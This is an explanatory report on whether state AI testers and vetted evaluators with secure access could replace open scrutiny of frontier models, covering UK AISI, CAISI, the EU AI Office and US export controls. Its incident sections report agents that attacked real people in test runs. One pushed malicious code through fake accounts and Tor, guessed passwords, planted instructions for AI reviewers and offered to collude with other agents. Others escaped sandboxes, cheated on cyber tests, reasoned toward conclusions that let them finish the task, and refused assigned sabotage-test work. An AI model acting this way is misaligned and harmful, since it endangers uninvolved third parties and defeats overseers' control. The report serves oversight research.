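# Government testers and secure model access as substitutes for open scrutiny of frontier AI

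## What open scrutiny does and what a lockdown would remove

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build nearly all of them, and most outsiders learn about these models by using them or reading what the companies publish. Open external scrutiny means that anyone outside the developer can examine a model, choose the questions and publish the results without permission. Examples include a university group that runs ten thousand prompts through a paid account and a lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing court cases and posts the transcript.

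Government bodies that test AI models often see a model before its release, but by agreement with the developer. Whether their work could substitute for open scrutiny became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic withheld its strongest model from the public and the US government began helping to decide who could use such models.

### What an examiner can see

A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it responds to any input. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued for locking down the AI laboratories in *Situational Awareness* (2024), described a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". Anyone who copies the file can run the model and train its safeguards away. Developers therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines, and users send in text and get text back.

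Outsiders can study such a model at three levels of access, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines for testers and regulators. With black-box access, an examiner asks questions and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or some of the intermediate numbers (activations) it computed. With white-box access, the examiner sees all the activations, can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the output, and can fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out behaviour that ordinary questions do not reveal.

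Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, though developers often hide this chain of thought from ordinary users. Charnock and colleagues class it with black-box access because it is text the model produces, not a view of its internals. It is still very useful to testers, since it can help show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it declined to try.

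An examiner may need more than access to the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors should also see training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of safety decisions, and should interview staff. A tester with access to all of one model's weights might still not know that the company runs a stronger model internally.

### Who examines frontier models now

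The developer does the most testing and has the deepest access. It usually publishes a summary, called a system card, when it releases a model. But it also has a product to ship, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

The two state testers that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Vetted evaluators are outside people or organisations that a developer or a state has approved for non-public access. The best known are small non-profits such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which "survive on whatever access they can negotiate", according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026).

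Academics mostly work with products anyone can buy, and Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessment likewise relies on public information and public products. Ordinary users are the largest group and have the least expertise, and they find things out by accident while trying to do something else.

### Degrees of lockdown

A lockdown restricts a model, its weights and research about it to a small authorised group, for security or to keep a lead over rivals. Lockdowns vary in strictness, and outsiders lose something different at each level.

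In the mildest form of lockdown, the developer releases the model only to approved partners. The developer may still publish test results, but academics and users lose access to the model and can no longer check those results themselves.

Tighter security around the weights is a separate step and need not shut out the public. A company can guard the weights closely and still sell the model's answers to anyone. But guarding the weights restricts deep examination, because white-box work needs either the weights or a controlled way of computing on them. Security can also extend well beyond the weights. Aschenbrenner's list includes data centres with no outside network connection, security clearances for research staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs.

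Classified research is the strictest form of lockdown. RAND, a research organisation that had already proposed security levels for model weights, has proposed a similar scale for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It considers these far harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Containing them means controlling people, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the buildings where defence organisations do this. They have armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks, whole zones where phones and fitness trackers are banned, and few staff who may enter more than one working area. Outsiders would no longer see publications from a classified AI project, and might not know that a given model exists.

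Outside access can also shrink without a lockdown. Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) lists five ways outside researchers fall behind a laboratory's own staff. Nardo expects outright non-release to be the most severe. The others are delay before release, safeguards that apply only to outsiders, price and usage limits, and the lack of fine-tuning.

### Claude Mythos as a partial lockdown

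In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into software, but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the model had already found thousands of "zero-days", flaws that a program's maintainers do not know about. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic invited about 150 more in June.

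Anthropic chose the launch partners to find holes in their own systems before attackers did, not to look for faults in Mythos. No university or AI safety group was among them. Everyone else had only the system card, risk report and long account of the model's hacking that Anthropic published. In a Reddit thread described by InfoQ (2026), people argued over whether the announcement was hype, but they had no way to settle the question.

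The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (2026) that the Commerce Department, no longer Anthropic, was deciding who could use the model, and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. A June 2026 executive order sought early government access to new models. In the same month, the US put temporary export restrictions on two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). When Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, approved partners got it but UK AISI did not, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

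The lockdown was partial because the public got a version of the model. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model sold to the public, with safeguards that pass high-risk requests to an older model. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, reports that Anthropic describes the September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as one model with different safeguards. If so, anyone can now examine the restricted model, but only with Fable's safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues warn that such safeguards can hide how capable a model is.

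### The substitution claim

The main argument for locking models down is that they could be stolen. Aschenbrenner expects AI to decide military competition between states, and argues that stolen weights would give a rival everything at once. He also argues that a country with a lead of one or two years could slow down to get safety right, but would have to race if its lead were only one or two months. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, repeats the argument about theft with newer evidence: cybersecurity start-ups have broken into leading AI companies within hours, so a state could presumably do so too.

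If that argument succeeds, somebody still has to check the models. The substitution claim is that state testers and vetted researchers with secure access can do it. The strong form of the claim is that they can replace open scrutiny without significant loss, while the weak form is that they can preserve part of it. The dispute over the weak form is about which part they preserve.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November 2026, comes close to the strong form. The government would define hazard levels, as it does for nuclear materials and pathogens, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal's reason is that outside researchers tend to arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas the Pentagon keeps inspectors in its contractors' plants while the work is going on.

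Brundage and colleagues hold the weak form because they think some secrecy is legitimate. They argue that many details that bear on safety should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret, so more publication cannot by itself produce well-founded trust. They think auditors could produce it by examining the confidential material and publishing their conclusions. They also expect public evidence to become less informative as developers keep some dangerous systems in-house and withhold details that would help attackers. Pre-release tests by UK AISI and CAISI support their case, having found problems that developers then fixed. But they call outside work without privileged access valuable, if insufficient, and they do not want to rely on governments alone for expertise and speed. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and similar bodies, which would stand to gain from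 such a system.

The technical half of the claim depends on structured access, in which outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface without holding a copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds that evaluators need to keep their tests secret just as developers need to protect their weights, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do both. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) also takes the weak form of the claim, backing both stronger public institutions for testing before release and support for independent assessments.

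Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, gives the main argument against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He predicts that in a secret project, a few dozen people would judge whether the most powerful AI systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He expects the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. He proposes instead that companies give at least ten thousand external researchers monitored access to every model they use internally, and publish their reasons for believing the models are safe. He guesses that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

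Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner would both guard the model weights, but they disagree about whether secrecy about everything else would work. Aschenbrenner thinks it could, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and a company can vet and watch that many. Kokotajlo expects China to find out regardless, and notes that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from Stalin. If he is right, locking down research would mostly keep out people who might have caught a mistake.

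Other critics object to the state tester itself. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI works through voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security risks and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She would rather fund a network of institutes at universities and non-profits that publish their methods and findings. The Washington Examiner article argues instead that the tests a state body would need do not exist yet. It proposes licensing private verifiers and letting them develop the science, which funding CAISI alone would not achieve.

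### Six functions of scrutiny

Open scrutiny now serves six functions, and any substitute has to serve them too. Open scrutiny serves some of them better than others. Academics with paid accounts rarely get more than black-box access, so a vetted evaluator may already be able to examine models in more depth.

1. Finding unknown flaws means noticing a fault that nobody had set out to test for. A researcher at Forethought, a small institute, reported in a comment under Nardo's essay that Fable kept blocking work that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking things through. A test plan for dangerous abilities would probably not have included that.

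2. Reaching deep enough means having the kind of access without which a given fault stays hidden. Suppose a model declines to explain how to make a toxin. A tester with the public version cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter stopped the answer, and a tester who can switch the filter off can.

3. Repeating a result independently means that someone with no stake in the outcome runs the same test on the same model. If a company reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a university group could send the requests again and count. Charnock and colleagues note that this takes stable access to the old version after a new one has replaced it, and that without such checks a developer can report only its best runs.

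4. Covering many kinds of harm means examining the dangers that different groups of people care about, and not only those that worry a security agency. CAISI looks mainly at risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A consumer group might ask whether the same model gives away personal data.

5. Informing the public means getting findings to the people they affect, in enough detail to act on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered the incident or required its disclosure. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. But the victim of a break-in sees only its own side of it, and the computer-security researcher Thorsten Holz, in *Who checks what AI can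 do?* (2026), wrote of this and similar cases at Anthropic and Meta that outsiders had no way to reproduce or verify what had happened.

6. Being free of the developer and the state means that neither can choose the examiner's questions, cut off the examiner's income or stop publication. An academic with a secure post could report that a model a ministry has just bought gives unreliable advice, and embarrass both the seller and the buyer. Few examiners with privileged access are in that position. METR, for one, depends on developers for early access and accepts computing credits from them, as Hatheway notes, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to secure it.

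## How government institutes test a frontier model

A government test begins with a voluntary agreement, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI relies on the laboratories' goodwill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that no AI company or federal agency is legally required to listen to CAISI.

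### From delivery to published result

Once the two sides have an agreement, the developer gives the institute access to the model, often before its public release, and may provide a version with weaker safeguards than the public one. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking, so that they do not hide what a model can do.

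The institute then needs a safe place to run the tests, because many current models work as agents that can write programs, run them and act on the results. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that evaluators run these actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. For hacking tests, UK AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent can still learn about the institute from inside a sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had put in a sandbox, identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite the staff's countermeasures.

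UK AISI described its tests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). The cheapest are automated. In some, staff ask the model a large set of questions, and another AI model marks the answers against criteria written by experts in the field. Others give the model tools and a longer task. Many of these are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden on a target computer, and a program can check whether it succeeded.

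Red teaming takes more human effort. A specialist tries to get dangerous help from the model or to break its safeguards. The specialist may work through the steps of a particular crime, or start from an open goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Uplift studies are slower still. They compare how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using existing tools such as internet search.

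UK AISI planned to start with automated tests and use more intensive ones only where the first results raised concerns. Automated testing would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report. A worrying result would lead to another week or two of work tailored to that model, and a serious one would lead to several weeks of expert red teaming. UK AISI called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards. It did not know how often the automated tests would miss a danger that the more intensive ones would have caught.

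Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. They can reword their prompts, train the model further or give it better software tools, and a determined attacker could do the same. In 2026 UK AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast AI appeared to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so scores can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

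The institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix. The public may get a summary. UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its evaluation within a week, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. CAISI has published less since June 2026, when the administration stopped it from releasing its model assessments. Neither institute passes or fails models. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an independent test to certify a model as safe.

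### UK AISI and CAISI compared

The United States has most of the leading developers, but Britain has a much larger institute. UK AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much, which would be a little under $90 million.

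| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
| Remit | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop ways of reducing them | To be industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice |
| Funding | Almost six times CAISI's | About $15 million in 2026 |
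| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with strong technical staff |
| Main subjects | Chemistry and biology, cyber, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, influence on people, criminal misuse | National security risks, the security of American AI systems, foreign models |

The number of tests is harder to compare. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, but one model can go through several evaluations. UK AISI's list of its work includes no equivalent total, though a single cyber test in July 2026 covered seven models.

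A bill that a House committee considered in June 2026 would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, and a broader draft proposed $100 million. Transformer doubts that money alone would be enough. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's restricted models days before the government's export controls took the model offline, and the results seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose them.

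CAISI widened its access on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. NIST says they should lead to voluntary product improvements and help the government understand what AI can do and how the United States compares with its rivals. The comparison with rivals has little to do with whether a model is safe for its users. UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience.

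The agreements also involve other parts of the US government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies. Evaluators from these agencies can take part in tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons specialist could ask a model secret questions. Nobody without a clearance could then check the questions or how the answers were marked.

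CAISI may since have changed its name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The following month, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently CAISI, as a partner.

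### What a state tester can do that a university cannot

Government testers' clearest advantage is their knowledge of threats. To judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and who is trying to take them. UK AISI says that such detailed work often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A university chemist could tell whether a model's answer was correct, but might not know whether it solved the problem holding back a real group. UK AISI can ask the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, which work closely with it, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

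State testers can also see how a company's defences work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its joint work with CAISI, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. In 2026 UK AISI attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI, systems that a university with a paid account can't access.

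These advantages depend on the company's consent or on secret information, so they make the tests deeper without making them easier to check.

### What the tests have found

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of security improvements they had made after tests by the two institutes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research, done in partnership with UK AISI, with identifying the problems. The notices from NIST and UK AISI do not describe the individual flaws and refer readers to the companies' posts, so the public had to learn the details from the companies themselves.

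Developers also credit state testers in their system cards. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI's larger staff and budget matter, but it is weak evidence about CAISI, because CAISI may report findings that developers cannot publish. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This count does not show how serious the flaws were or how many remained.

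UK AISI has also developed its own attacks. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different dangerous requests. The method worked against the best-defended systems.

AISI's broadest publication is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests. It compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures in chemistry and biology. It also scores models on hacking tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and tracks early signs of autonomy, including success at simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers. A university can test models that are on sale, but would find it hard to build a similar series that includes unreleased ones.

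In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. In July it found that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures matter for a lockdown because they suggest how soon similar hacking ability would become freely available.

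Some of UK AISI's work goes beyond national security. It has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how the wording of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, and how AI persuades people. It also looks for models that might work against their developers. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused some of the work.

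### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's most revealing result came from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the institute ran seven models, for a total of 122 runs, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. They had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

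In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the target system was getting software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there that belonged to a real developer with no connection to the test. The model was attempting a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target will later install.

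Mythos 5 used the Tor anonymity network to get round GitHub's sign-up checks, created an account and submitted a change containing malicious code. It emailed the developer and used fake identities to press for approval. An outside programmer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them. It then tried to add the malicious code again, but the developer never approved it.

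Mythos 5 misbehaved in eight other runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic found it repeatedly guessing the password of the evaluation computer in six of them. In five, it tried to plant instructions for any AI system that might review its code. UK AISI also found an agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

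On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, but the institute was not monitoring the agents in real time. It found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Members of the public, not government testers, refused the malicious code.

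UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because that had not seemed necessary. Some of the task instructions also contained an error that ruled out the intended solution, but in some runs an agent misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

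The institute published this on 4 August, a week after the discovery. In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely.

### Two investigations of the same model

UK AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on 23 October. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. During the test, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas".

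The researchers took Mythos 5 back to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a model continues from a condensed summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited this summary, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where a program generated the internet's replies so that nobody could be harmed.

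After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it attacked every time. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project and inferred that the developer was an AI agent, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any of the models, supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If the errors had been unmotivated, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion.

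The researchers also tested eight models on 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The figure was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tools were returning fabricated information.

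UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer Claude models did better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and may have held back for that reason. UK AISI could not determine why the models did better, partly because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained them.

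Even so, no university could have carried out this investigation on a model reserved for approved partners. The researchers had the records of the original runs, and they could switch off the cyber classifiers and read each model's full chain of thought. They also had access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from UK AISI before the model's release.

Outsiders can read the methods and results but cannot check them against the original records. UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a small number of researchers at each organisation could see the records without redactions. UK AISI is also sharing them with METR, a private evaluator, which will independently review UK AISI's work.

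### Making the tests safer

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, set up live monitoring of tests and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and staff now have to justify it each time.

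The new controls restrict the test, so it may underestimate what a model could do in a real attacker's hands. They may also make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. But a state tester that runs the most dangerous models with their safeguards off needs these controls, because it cannot rely on outsiders to stop those models.

The institute also searched about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour that it had missed, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. Developers can miss such behaviour too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic found three of the cases in July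 by searching roughly 141,000 records. It found the fourth in August while gathering material to share with METR, in a set of records that its search had missed.

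## Who can refuse, overrule or silence a state tester

UK AISI was free to publish its own mistakes in the July incident. CAISI runs similar tests but probably could not have done the same, because White House officials had told it in June to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed.

A tester depends on others to give it the model, act on its findings and let it publish. The European Commission differs from the two institutes because it enforces the EU's AI Act and can also evaluate models itself.

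| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Developers decide, and UK AISI cannot compel them | Developers decide, though the White House can put pressure on them | The Commission can demand access by law |
| Acting on findings | Developers, ministers and regulators | Developers, the White House and government departments | The Commission can order changes, fine a company or take a model off the market |
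| Publishing | UK AISI, within the terms it agrees with developers | White House officials, who stopped CAISI's reports | The Commission, which must protect companies' confidential information |

### The dispute over UK AISI's access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI would need new legislation to compel a company to share a model. The institute managed without that power for almost three years, until the US government intervened in September 2026.

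Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI on 1 September. In its announcement, Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access to the model and that the company was working with the US government to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

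Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

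On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' summary of the report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the gap between the two newspaper reports. The reversal became public about 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. UK AISI eventually got the model, but testing it weeks after release can't help the developer fix a flaw before the first customers get the model.

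A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared their models with partners. That is reasonable for a model that is good at finding software flaws. The official also said that US agencies had been the first to get access to every new frontier model. If so, that policy had not stopped Anthropic from giving UK AISI early access to models before Mythos 5.1.

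The reversal let developers share their models with UK AISI but did not require them to. The White House could make the same request again, and a company that depends on Washington's goodwill would find it hard to refuse.

### The European Commission's power to demand a model

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) lists them by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can call for documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model and demand the access it needs to do so, and under Article 93 it can order corrective measures. Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate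 models before their release.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies with "systemic risk" models, the Act's category for the most capable ones, also received questions about their additional duties.

On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). None of these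 accounts describes the Commission demanding access to a model, though it could do so without announcing it.

The Commission also has few people to do the testing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can only investigate what it knows about. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

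A stricter lockdown could weaken the Commission's position further. The Act applies to American companies because they supply the European market. If a company releases a model only to organisations in the United States, as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5.1, it could argue that the Act does not apply. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has already raised the related question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to answer when journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU.

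### CAISI and the June export controls

The June export controls stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign national, Stan reports, citing Bloomberg. Anthropic presumably suspended both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality.

The Commerce Department imposed the controls, but Transformer describes a struggle among people close to the president rather than reliance on tests by the department's own institute, CAISI. Those people included the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI also played only a minor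 part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This account relies on press reports and unnamed sources, which may understate how much CAISI's advice influenced the decision. But CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders could not tell whether the controls were too strict, too weak or unrelated to what the testers had found.

The institute also lost two leaders in four months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns would also have been judging his former employer's models, which was an ordinary reason for caution. Chris Fall then took over and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris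 Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff were reporting to the White House. An acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time to defend CAISI, and a director the White House can remove within days has a strong reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

UK AISI has no direct power over companies either, but it seems to have more influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute contributes to regulators' work. This influence depends partly on personal connections, so a new prime minister could end it without changing any law.

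### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. The order set up a new process for reviewing frontier models and put national security agencies in charge.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
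2. The government measures the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides whether the model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
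4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. An earlier draft reportedly asked for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the arrangement as an "early look" that will make the government more aware of security risks.

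The order puts US agencies ahead of any other trusted partner, which helps explain the dispute over UK AISI. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

The order gives CAISI no decision to make. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

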